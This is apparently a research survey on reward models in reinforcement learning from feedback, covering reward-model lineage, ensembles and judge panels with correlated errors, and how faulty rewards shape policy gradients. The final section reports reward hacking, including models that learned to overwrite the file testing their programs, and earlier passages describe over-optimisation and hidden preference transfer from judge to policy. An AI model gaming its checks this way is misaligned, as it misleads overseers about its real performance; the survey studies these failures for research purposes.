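Malik and colleagues found that building the reward model on whichever language model makes the best judge can fail in reinforcement learning, although the earlier results seem to favour it. Their policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it by PPO with 17 different reward models and measured its average score on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills, which was 54.1 before this training. They also used 113 reward models, including these 17, to pick the best of 16 answers from the same policy.

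The table groups the 17 models by starting model and training data. Tulu and Skywork are collections of comparisons. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Starting model of the reward model | Comparisons | Number | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
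| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork alone | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, with labels flipped | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 answers, yet they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. The nine reward models in the top row improved it by 5.4 to 6.6 points, almost regardless of their benchmark scores. Some of these runs used the same comparisons, learning rate and number of passes through the data, and differed only in the starting model. In those runs, replacing Tulu with Llama Instruct reduced the gain by three to six points, or at least half.

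Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy, but their evidence comes from one policy and three mismatched reward models. The mismatch was also narrow. For technical reasons they used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu come from the same pretrained model and differ in their later training. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when the policy and the reward model have different pretraining, which is the case that matters most for shared misconceptions.

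*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also offers a probable counterexample. It reports that a Llama 3.1 policy improved by an average of 9.0% over 20 benchmarks after PPO with a specially pretrained scorer of 7 billion parameters. Meta did not release Llama 3.1 in that size, so the scorer probably did not come from Llama 3.1.

### Why the starting model might matter

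Malik and colleagues did not test why their Llama-based reward models failed. One possibility is that a reward model scores answers more accurately when they resemble what its own starting model would write. The best-of-16 results are evidence against the simplest version of this idea, because there the Llama-based reward models chose very well among the Tulu policy's own answers. They may still have misjudged the answers the policy wrote later, since PPO can train a policy to write text it would hardly ever have produced at the start, whereas best-of-16 only selects from what it already writes. A poor fit to the policy's answers could also explain the third row of the table, since the Tulu comparisons include answers by this policy. But all three Llama-based reward models were trained on the Tulu comparisons, and two of them on the other collection as well, so missing data cannot explain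 their failure.

The scale of the scores could also matter. Best-of-N uses only their order, while PPO also depends on how far apart they are. Malik and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reward variance affects training. If the Llama-based reward models ranked the answers correctly but gave them nearly equal scores, the KL penalty would have outweighed the differences. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a penalty 35% lower, which is equivalent to multiplying every score by about 1.5, and the gap remained. A small difference in scale is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a large one is still possible.

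Reward models of the same lineage as the policy may instead help because they agree with it. In the formula above, agreement puts extra weight on π₀. That could protect the policy's existing abilities while it learns to follow instructions more exactly, which would raise its test scores without correcting any misconceptions. The gains are real, because the nine tests are independent of the reward models. But an average over tests doesn't show whether training made the policy more consistent on questions it already sometimes answered correctly or replaced wrong answers it had preferred.

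An experiment to separate these explanations would need at least two policies and two reward models of matching lineages, trained on the same comparisons, with every policy trained on every reward model. If each policy improved most with its own relative, the match would be what matters, and not some general virtue of Tulu-based reward models. Researchers could then

- rescale the scores to have the same spread on each policy's answers, which should close the gap if the training signal is responsible;
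- test each reward model's ranking on answers from late in training, where a poor fit should show up as lower accuracy;
- count rescues and regressions on questions where the policy's favourite answer is wrong, which would reveal whether agreement was standing in for quality.

### Experiments that change the judge

No study from 2026 seems to have run this whole design, but some have run parts of it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) kept the policy fixed and changed the judge's model family. Their policies, with one to two billion parameters, wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model, instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. It scored each list by the log-probability it gave that list. A paired run used a judge that preferred another animal.

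After 80 steps of GRPO, the policy's preference had moved towards the animal its own judge preferred in 17 of 46 usable experiments, although the lists never named the animals. Kim and Choi detected no such transfer in any of the 46 when they took the judge from the other model family. Larger judges also failed to pass on the preference, even those from the policy's own family. These judges' preference did affect their scores, but it raised the scores of different lists. A copy of the policy tends to favour the lists that also shift the policy's own preference.

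This is direct evidence that a judge can influence a close copy of itself in ways it cannot influence other models. It might help explain the result in RewardBench 2, but the influence was very small. A typical shift changed the relative probability of the two animals by about 7%, and the policy's sampled answers rarely changed. The experiment also measured a hidden preference rather than accuracy, but judges that favoured rude or harsh answers passed on those traits too, so errors could be passed on the same way. Because the judge's score was a log-probability, its correlation with the policy's own log-probability was 0.98 or higher. The scores of a reward model trained on comparisons would probably correlate less closely with the policy's log-probabilities.

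Different pretraining does not guarantee different errors either. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two policies, one from Llama and one from Qwen, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The judges were Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo models, each from a different developer. At a strict setting, where they accepted about a third of the policy's answers, all four tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The Llama policy could name 187 of these capitals before training, but afterward it no longer gave 89 to 98% of them, depending on the judge. On general questions, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88% of the time.

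The Qwen judge affected the Llama policy more than the Qwen policy, which refused to name 82% of the capitals it had known. This gives no evidence that relatedness made the errors worse, but the comparison is confounded because the Llama policy was also quicker to refuse to name these capitals when rejections were random. The policies had not learned anything false. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama policy still correctly named 95% of the capitals it had refused to name.

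The reward models passed almost no knowledge of individual answers to the policies. Even when an answer key or a much stronger judge provided the reward, training added only about one corrected answer per hundred new questions. Building the reward model on a different language model may therefore correct a policy on the training questions without improving its recall of other facts.

The language model a judge is built on seems to matter least when the judge can check answers against a reference solution, because it then has less need of what it learned in pretraining. *DRT* (2026) trains models to reason about images and text, and gives its judges a reference solution and a marking scheme. Scores from judges of other model families correlated at about 0.94 with those of a Qwen judge, and the trained policy's accuracy hardly depended on the judge's family.

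### One network for both jobs

A policy and a reward model are most closely related when they share parameters. Ziegler and colleagues tried this in 2019, using a single network with one output layer for generating text and another for scoring it. They hoped that training the network to generate text would also improve its scoring enough that the policy could not exploit the reward model. Sharing parameters would also have saved computation.

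They tried several times to have the reward model and the policy share parameters, but could not make it work. They had at most 60,000 labelled examples for the reward model, while the policy trained on two million of its own answers. To keep the scoring accurate as the policy's training changed the shared parameters, they had to repeat the labelled examples many times. The reward model overfitted to those examples, so they went back to two separate networks.

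*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) gives some theoretical support to the original hope. It analyzes small changes to a network that improve the policy's score without altering the judge. If the policy and judge have separate networks, the policy can change in any direction. If they share one, the analysis assumes that training the judge and a third component, an editor, constrains every direction in the shared parameters. The policy can then change freely only in its own small output layer, which leaves much less room to exploit the judge. Ziegler and colleagues' experience suggests that this assumption is hard to satisfy when labels are scarce. The analysis also covers only exploitation, and a judge that is difficult to exploit may still share the policy's errors.

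## Do several reward models together remove the errors that one would share?

Developers can score each answer with several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine the scores, usually by averaging them. They hope that the models will make different mistakes, so that the average is right where a single reward model is wrong.

### What averaging removes

Three of the reward models from the example about Australia's capital show how this can work. Model A ranks the right answer first, B favors Sydney as the policy does, and D overrates Auckland. Their average scores for "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Auckland" are 2, 1.33 and 1.33, so the average ranks the right answer first although two of the three models do not. At λ = 1, training on this average raises the share of right answers from 30% to 45%. If a second copy of B replaces D, the averages become 2, 2.67 and 0, and training lowers the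 share from 30% to 20%.

In general, we can write the error of reward model i on answer y as b(y) + eᵢ(y), where b is common to all the models and eᵢ is the model's own, with an average of zero over many training runs. The average of n models then has the error

b(y) + ( e₁(y) + … + eₙ(y) ) / n

If the models' own errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the second term has standard deviation σ/√n. Quadrupling the number of models halves this standard deviation, but adding models does not change b.

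Averaging reward models makes a wrong ranking more likely when the models favor the wrong answer on average. Suppose the correct answer, "Canberra", leads "Sydney" by 0.5 points on average over many training runs, with a standard deviation of 1. A single reward model ranks the two correctly 69% of the time, and an average of 25 does so 99.4% of the time. But if "Canberra" trails by 0.5 points on average, a single model is right 31% of the time and an average of 25 only 0.6%.

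Monteiro Paes and colleagues analyze training a policy on the average score of n reward models. They treat the models as independent draws from a distribution of training runs, with bounded scores. They prove that as n grows, the policy's true reward converges to that of a policy trained on the expected score, at a rate of 1/√n. This limiting policy is the best available at that KL penalty if the expected score equals the true reward, but if the expected score is biased, the policy is fitted to the bias.

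Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the theorem using their bound on the loss from reward error. This bound loosens as the penalty shrinks, so a lightly penalised policy may need a much larger ensemble for the same guarantee. They did not test the theorem with real ensembles.

Disagreement within the ensemble does not reveal the common error either. The difference between one model's score and the average is eᵢ minus the average of the e's, because b cancels out. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point and cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving, in which using disagreement to decide which comparisons people should label next worked no better than choosing them at random.

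### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Judges that return verdicts instead of scores can vote. If each pair of judges has an error correlation of γ, the share of right votes varies as much as it would with

n_eff = n / ( 1 + (n − 1)γ )

independent voters. This effective number never exceeds 1/γ, as Aksu (2026) notes in *Odds Law*, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a thousand judges are worth only about ten.

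Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine language models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation over 1,000 items was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective voters. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6.

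All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94% by majority vote. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

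Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, a task much closer to a reward model's.

Correlation alone does not determine whether a large panel will get the right answer. Aksu gives the exact condition for judges who are independent once we fix the circumstances they share, such as the question. As the panel grows, the probability that its majority is wrong approaches the probability that the circumstances give each judge less than a 50% chance of being right. The table shows two imaginary panels that answer yes-or-no questions.

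| Panel | Accuracy of each judge | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Accuracy of a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 100% on half the questions, 60% on the rest | 80% | 0.25 | 100% |
| Misled | 90% on four fifths of the questions, 40% on the rest | 80% | 0.25 | 80% |

Both panels have at most four effective voters, but the unsure panel approaches perfect accuracy as it grows. The misled panel improves while it is small, with three judges right about 85% of the time, but as it grows further its accuracy falls back to the 80% of a single judge. Adding judges can therefore overcome a shared difficulty, though slowly, but it can't push the error rate below a certain level when the judges share a misconception.

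### Ensembles trained on the same comparisons

The first systematic experiments with ensembles in RLHF date from 2023. That year, Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five small reward models from the same pretrained model on the same comparisons (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*). The five differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. A much larger reward model stood in for the true reward and labelled the training comparisons.

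Coste and colleagues found that, with best-of-N sampling at N = 12,500, an ensemble of five reward models achieved a final true reward about 30% higher than the average for the same models used individually. When they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, the advantage grew to about 75%. With these noisy labels, averaging the five scores still led to over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. Taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models avoided this.

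The setup of this experiment favoured ensembles. The labels came from the same scorer that defined the true reward, so the only mistakes in them were random flips. Real labellers also make consistent mistakes, which every member of the ensemble would learn.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five T5 models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, so they could compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

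The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they agreed 57% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 40% if they did not. So even the random seed used in pretraining affects a reward model's choices, in addition to the inherited values described in the previous section.

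The ensembles with different pretraining also gave better results. In best-of-64 sampling with three-billion-parameter reward models, the chosen summaries beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining and 90.0% with one whose members did not. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it might share the smaller models' errors, but a separate language model ranked the three methods in the same order. On a second task, helpful dialogue, that language model rated both kinds of ensemble above a single reward model, with no significant difference between the two.

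Reinforcement learning still found errors that all five members shared, even when their pretraining differed:

- When the reward was helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, from about 8% in the human comparisons.
- When it was summary quality, summaries became twice as long, and the longest passage copied from the original post also doubled in length.
- When it was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

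The labellers' taste does not fully explain these failures, because lists were about as common in the answers people rejected as in the ones they preferred. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the policy far from the answers in the comparisons, to where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The five models had the same architecture and data sources, so different random seeds may not have been enough to make them extrapolate differently.

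### Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) goes further by mixing model families. The reward for a mathematics solution was the average log-probability that four judges gave to "Yes" when asked about its quality. One judge was the policy itself, a Qwen model, and the others were Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. Accuracy on GSM8K rose at first and then fell while the average reward kept rising. Using four families did not prevent over-optimisation, although the policy's scoring of its own solutions may have contributed to it.

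Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They compared multiple-choice answers from 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%.

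A regression then related this agreement to the models' characteristics. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher when two models shared a developer and 7.6 points higher when they shared an architecture. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was about 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on Helm, where a shared developer added only 2.2. Choosing judges from different companies therefore helps, but choosing the most accurate model from each company removes some or all of the benefit.

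These figures probably overstate how many misconceptions the models share. Some wrong options are tempting to anyone, and accurate models may fail mostly on questions that have such an option or a faulty answer key. But shared errors affect a panel's vote in the same way whatever their cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote failed even though some model had chosen the correct answer.

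### When a whole panel agrees on a wrong answer

Voting works better when an answer can take many forms, because wrong answers can then differ from one another. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem. Four models from different families (Qwen, DeepSeek, Claude and Kimi) then solved the problem without seeing those solutions, and the system picked the solution whose answer had the most support among the four. The table compares this method with other ways of choosing from the same 12 solutions.

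| Method of choosing | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the 12 solutions | 36.7% | 95.2% | 33.3% |
| One model scores each solution | 30.0% | 93.2% | 26.3% |
| Best of four trained reward models | 56.7% | 95.6% | 32.3% |
| Panel of four families | 56.7% | 96.6% | 35.9% |
| A right solution whenever there is one | 56.7% | 98.6% | 53.0% |

The panel found every correct solution available on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, but closed only a small part of the gap on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its lead over the best trained reward model could be due to chance on both MATH-500 and GPQA.

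The panel also adds the knowledge of three other strong models, so its success need not come from independent errors. Liu checked this by comparing panels of different models with panels that sampled a single model repeatedly, at equal average accuracy. The panels of different models scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, but the advantage almost disappeared on AIME 2025 and GPQA. The average error correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models of different families, so changing the family reduced it much less than changing the model.

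Liu calls the rate at which the whole panel agrees on one wrong answer the shared-error floor. In the simplest version of the model, with M judges, it is

floor = s^M × E[ (1 − p)^M ]

where p is the chance that a judge solves a given problem, E averages over problems, and s is the chance that a wrong judge gives the most tempting wrong answer. The formula falls quickly with M unless s is close to 1 and some problems defeat every model.

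The four models were unanimously wrong on 6 of the 198 GPQA problems (3%). They were unanimous on only about 26, so nearly a quarter of their unanimous answers were wrong. Liu's case study reports no such failure among 530 mathematics problems. This is hard to reconcile with the main results, which put the rate of unanimous errors at 0.4% on MATH-500 (two problems) and 4% on the harder OlympiadBench. Unanimity was still strong evidence of a correct answer on MATH-500, where 99.5% of unanimous answers were right.

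Two of the six GPQA cases were marking errors, in which the panel's answer was correct but worded differently from the reference. In the other four, all the models had followed the same convention or rule of thumb:

- They gave an enthalpy of formation per mole, where the reference gives it per gram.
- They linked an absorption line to the 21-centimetre line of hydrogen and answered accordingly, where the reference names the cold atomic interstellar medium.
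- They made the same assumption about the timing of a particle accelerator and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.
- They identified the right fluorinated molecule but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

The enthalpy case is arguably a matter of units rather than a false belief. But a model could pick up all four mistakes from textbooks, which every developer's training data probably includes.

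Agreement between models can still be a useful training reward. Liu fine-tuned models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on solutions that a panel of models agreed with, which recovered most of the gain from using correct reference answers. But such a reward would also reinforce any wrong answer that the whole panel agrees with.

### A different kind of judge

If models that write out their reasoning share mistakes, a judge that works differently might catch them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests this by comparing two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with inexpensive language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no text. Both kinds of judge evaluated essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

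The test used the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident from each of seven sets of ratings. The language models gave the same wrong verdict in 242 of 252 cases (96.0%), compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, they gave the same wrong verdict in 86.5% of cases, compared with an expected 47.9%. Taking the judges' median verdict never significantly beat the best single judge.

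Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human ratings. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges also worked from Rao and Callison-Burch's own versions of the rating criteria, which may have left out conventions that the human raters followed. The Decider is not fully independent of the language models, since it is a fine-tuned Qwen model and its training code uses an OpenAI model to label some of the data. The result shows that a different output format does not make a judge independent, but it cannot show how many of the shared verdicts were misconceptions.

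### Where one more checker can change the result

A checker with a different source of evidence, such as a program that runs tests, should make errors that are more independent. But giving it only one vote on a panel limits what it can do. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven language models judge 3,241 computer programs and then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the available tests. Replacing one vote changes the count by at most one, so it can reverse the verdict only when the panel is split four to three.

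That happened for 16.2% of the programs. Replacing a randomly chosen judge raised accuracy on those programs by 11.2 percentage points and changed nothing on the rest. Of the panel's 569 errors, 370 could not be corrected this way because the majority was too large. Always replacing a judge from the majority side worked better, raising overall accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%, but the tests alone were right 87.6% of the time. The comparison favours the tests, because Shu defined a correct program as one that passes the full set, so the partial set could never reject a correct one. Even so, developers who have a checker this accurate would do better to rely on it than to give it one vote in seven.

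Averaging the scores avoids this limit. One reward model can outweigh six others if it favors the right answer by more than the six combined favor the wrong one. But one badly mistaken reward model can outweigh six correct ones in the same way, and a policy trained on the average will tend to find the answers where this happens.

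## Which reward errors does reinforcement learning amplify, and which cancel out?

The formula for the optimal policy treats every prompt separately, so a wrong reward on one prompt affects only the answers to that prompt. But a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, and each training step adjusts them using rewards from hundreds of prompts. A mistake on a single prompt may therefore have almost no effect, while a mistake that recurs across many prompts can have a much larger effect than the formula predicts.

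### Why one wrong reward matters so little

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) starts from the puzzle of why training on majority-vote rewards often recovers most of the improvement that correct reference answers would give. Majority voting needs no labels because it rewards every sampled answer that matches the policy's own most frequent answer. On any single prompt, this sharpens the policy towards that answer, making it more frequent even if it is wrong.

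Their explanation begins with how GRPO computes an update. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt. From these advantages, training computes a gradient gᵢ for each of the B prompts in a batch, which is the change in the parameters that would most increase the probability of the better-rewarded answers. It then adds the gradients together and takes a small step in the direction of the sum:

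G = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B

In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the answers to that prompt, and the other prompts accounted for the rest. In the first batch of one training run, there were 76 prompts that had both right and wrong answers and where the majority answer was wrong. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the combined update would still make a right answer more likely on 82% of those 76 prompts.

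Most rewards can also be correct even when the majority answer is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports a case in which 37% of the majority answers were correct but 92% of the rewards were. Wrong answers usually differ from one another, so most of them don't match the wrong majority and rightly get no reward. This effect should be weaker for models that reason before answering, since Althoubi found that their wrong answers agree more often.

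### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let G* be the update that correct rewards would produce and G the update from faulty ones. Wilson and colleagues split G into two parts:

G = (1 − β) G* + E

The number β is the shrinkage, the share of the correct update that the faulty rewards fail to deliver. E is the misdirection, a change at right angles to the correct one. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, so it slows training without changing what the policy learns. Only misdirection changes the direction. If R is the length of E divided by the length of G*, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

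cos(G, G*) = (1 − β) / √( (1 − β)² + R² )

A cosine of 1 means both updates point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the faulty rewards push the policy away from the correct direction. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, β was 0.02 and R was 0.24, which gives a cosine of 0.97, or an angle of 14 degrees.

The size of the misdirection depends on how the errors on different prompts add up:

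R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × ( 1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e ) / ( 1 + (B − 1)ρ_g )

Here ε is the fraction of prompts with a wrong label, s_e is the typical size of a prompt's misdirecting error, and s_g is the typical size of its correct gradient. Error coherence, ρ_e, measures how much the errors on different prompts point in the same direction, and ρ_g measures the same for the correct gradients. The sum of unrelated vectors grows only with the square root of their number because they partly cancel, while the sum of vectors that share a direction eventually grows in proportion to their number.

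Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, errors and correct gradients are equally large, and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0), R is 0.22 with 256 prompts in a batch and 0.08 with 2,560, and it approaches zero as the batch grows. If the errors are as coherent as the correct gradients (ρ_e = 0.02), R is 0.35 with 256 prompts and 0.31 with 2,560, and it never falls below 0.30. In general, this floor is ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g).

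Wilson and colleagues measured how closely gradients from different prompts align for Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems. The average cosine between the correct gradients of two prompts was 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. For the errors of majority vote, it was 0.0004 and 0.0002 respectively, about the same as for random rewards.

### Equal error rates, different directions

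If a checker reverses each reward independently with probability ε, an answer whose correct reward is r receives (1 − 2ε)r + ε on average. The constant ε disappears when GRPO subtracts the average, so the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the correct one. Reversing 20% of rewards at random therefore shrinks the expected update to 60% of its correct size but doesn't change its direction.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues needed a measure that allows for sampling noise, because even two updates from correct rewards differ if they come from different prompts. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine between two such updates was 0.842, and between two majority-vote updates it was 0.831. The cosine between a majority-vote update on half the prompts and a correct-reward update on the other half was 0.834. Dividing this by the geometric mean of the first two gives the corrected cosine, 0.834 / √(0.842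 × 0.831) = 0.997. The table gives the corrected cosine for several rewards applied to the same answers. Values slightly above 1 are due to chance.

| Reward | Answers given the wrong reward | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards, about 20% reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct rewards, about 20% reversed by a length rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Match with one randomly chosen answer | 18.9% | 0.961 |
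| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |
| Length of the answer | – | −0.415 |

The length rule marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. It made as many mistakes as the random reversals, but its mistakes favoured short answers on every prompt, and the update was about 73 degrees from the correct direction. When the rule reversed 31% of the rewards, the cosine of that angle fell to −0.129. Majority vote had a corrected cosine of 1, within the margin of error, on all five models tested.

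The learned reward model's update was about 11 degrees away from the correct one (95% confidence interval for cosine similarity, 0.974 to 0.991). That angle is small for a single update, but an error that always points the same way accumulates over a long run. Coherence alone does not predict the size of the effect. The reward model's errors were more coherent than the length rule's (0.054 versus 0.043), yet the reward model's update was far closer to the correct one. The effect also depends on how large the errors are, and any part of the shared error that lies along the correct direction only rescales the update.

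### What majority-vote training leaves uncorrected

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same prompts in the same order, once with correct rewards and once with rewards based on majority votes. After 20 steps, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 26 percentage points with correct rewards and 24 with majority votes. The accuracy of the most frequent answer among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with correct rewards, but only to 77.2% with majority votes. Majority-vote training therefore produced about 90% of the gain in single-answer accuracy but only a quarter of the gain in the accuracy of the most frequent answer.

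Those remaining gains still matter, because sharpening the policy's answers to each problem separately would not correct a wrong majority answer. Of the 134 hardest test problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start, and 13 of these had a right one after majority-vote training. That is 20%, nearly three times the 7% expected from chance variation between samples. The policy never trained on these problems, so training on other problems must have helped. A reward computed without the right answer to a problem can therefore still help to correct the policy's answer, if the reward is right often enough on other problems.

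Correct rewards still outperformed majority vote, although their updates were nearly identical. Doubling the batch size did not clearly close the gap, so noise within a batch is probably not the reason. The errors of majority vote may add up from step to step. Their average cosine between steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for correct gradients, so they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, even over nine steps. The labels also had to come from the current policy. Majority answers from the original model were almost as accurate, but they produced only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for answers from the current policy.

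These were short runs on one model, and Qwen models sometimes improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Longer runs often collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe one where the accuracy of majority-vote rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the measured reward kept rising. Small amounts of outside checking helped. In one study, correct labels for a fifth of the problems prevented collapse if researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

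### A wrong answer that many prompts accept

The measurements above compare whole updates, whereas Li and colleagues followed a single wrong answer through training. They used a task small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters learned to multiply two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts with 100 possible two-digit answers each. For each prompt, the checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. This wrong answer was different for every prompt in one version and the same for all 64 in another, with other versions in between. The checker's error rate was the same in every version.

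Suppose the policy gives the wrong answer h equally often on all 64 prompts, and the checker accepts half of everything the policy writes. Where the checker accepts h, its advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and where the checker rejects it, 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. If 16 prompts accept h, the total push is 16 × 0.5 − 48 × 0.5 = −16, so h becomes less probable, even on prompts that reward it. If 48 prompts accept it, the total is +16. In general, the direction of the push is the sign of

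u − V

where V is the share of the policy's answers that the checker accepts, and u is the share of prompts that accept h. Li and colleagues weight each prompt in u by how often the policy gives h there and by how strongly training on that prompt affects the others. As the policy improves, V rises. At V = 0.9, the push on an answer that 48 prompts accept becomes 48 × 0.1 − 16 × 0.9 = −9.6, so training can amplify a wrong answer at first and suppress it later.

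This covers only one way prompts affect each other, and Li and colleagues found other effects about as large. The weighted version correctly predicted the direction of change for 93% of the averages they checked, but for only 70% of individual prompts.

The main experiment fit the general pattern. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the probability that the policy gave to accepted answers. When each prompt had its own wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5% and raised accuracy from 44% to 97%. When all prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16% after training and accuracy reached only 84%. The share ranged from 2% to 56% across these runs, so the average alone does not establish amplification. The result was much clearer with GRPO, where the share rose by 66 percentage points when every prompt accepted the same wrong answer and fell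 by 10 points when only one prompt did.

Li and colleagues also gave every prompt its own copy of the network, so that training on one prompt could not affect another. Accuracy then stayed at 96% however many prompts shared a wrong answer, even when all of them did. Sharing parameters therefore helped the policy discard isolated mistakes but made it worse at discarding widespread ones. At the two highest learning rates with the Adam optimiser, however, training amplified even the isolated mistakes.

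A KL penalty did not solve the problem. It pulled the policy back towards the filter result, in which accepted answers keep their original proportions. For isolated mistakes, this cancelled the benefit of sharing parameters, and a strong penalty reduced accuracy from 98% to 82%.

In a final test, Li and colleagues used a checker that accepted two wrong answers to each of 64 prompts, one specific to that prompt and one common to all of them. They compared two repairs that each corrected 64 errors. In one, the checker stopped accepting the common answer, and in the other, it stopped accepting the prompt-specific answers. After training, accuracy was 98.7% with the common answer removed and 90.9% with the prompt-specific answers removed. At a higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 points (95% confidence interval 22 to 55). The checker's own reward was above 97% in every case, so it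 did not reveal the difference.

### Does training inherit reward hacking or amplify it?

These results bear on a dispute about reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing the intended task. The dispute is over whether training amplifies this behaviour or only preserves what the policy inherits from the base model, as the filter result implies.

Gupta and Joshi describe evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies some reward errors and cancels others. Zhang trained a model on programming problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. The faulty tests inflated the training reward by about eight points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and wrong programs that passed did not become more common over 800 steps. Khalifa and colleagues trained models that could overwrite the file that tested their programs. They first fine-tuned six of the models on examples,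 1.2% of which showed a program overwriting the file. Two of the six began doing this within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without such examples also learned to hack.

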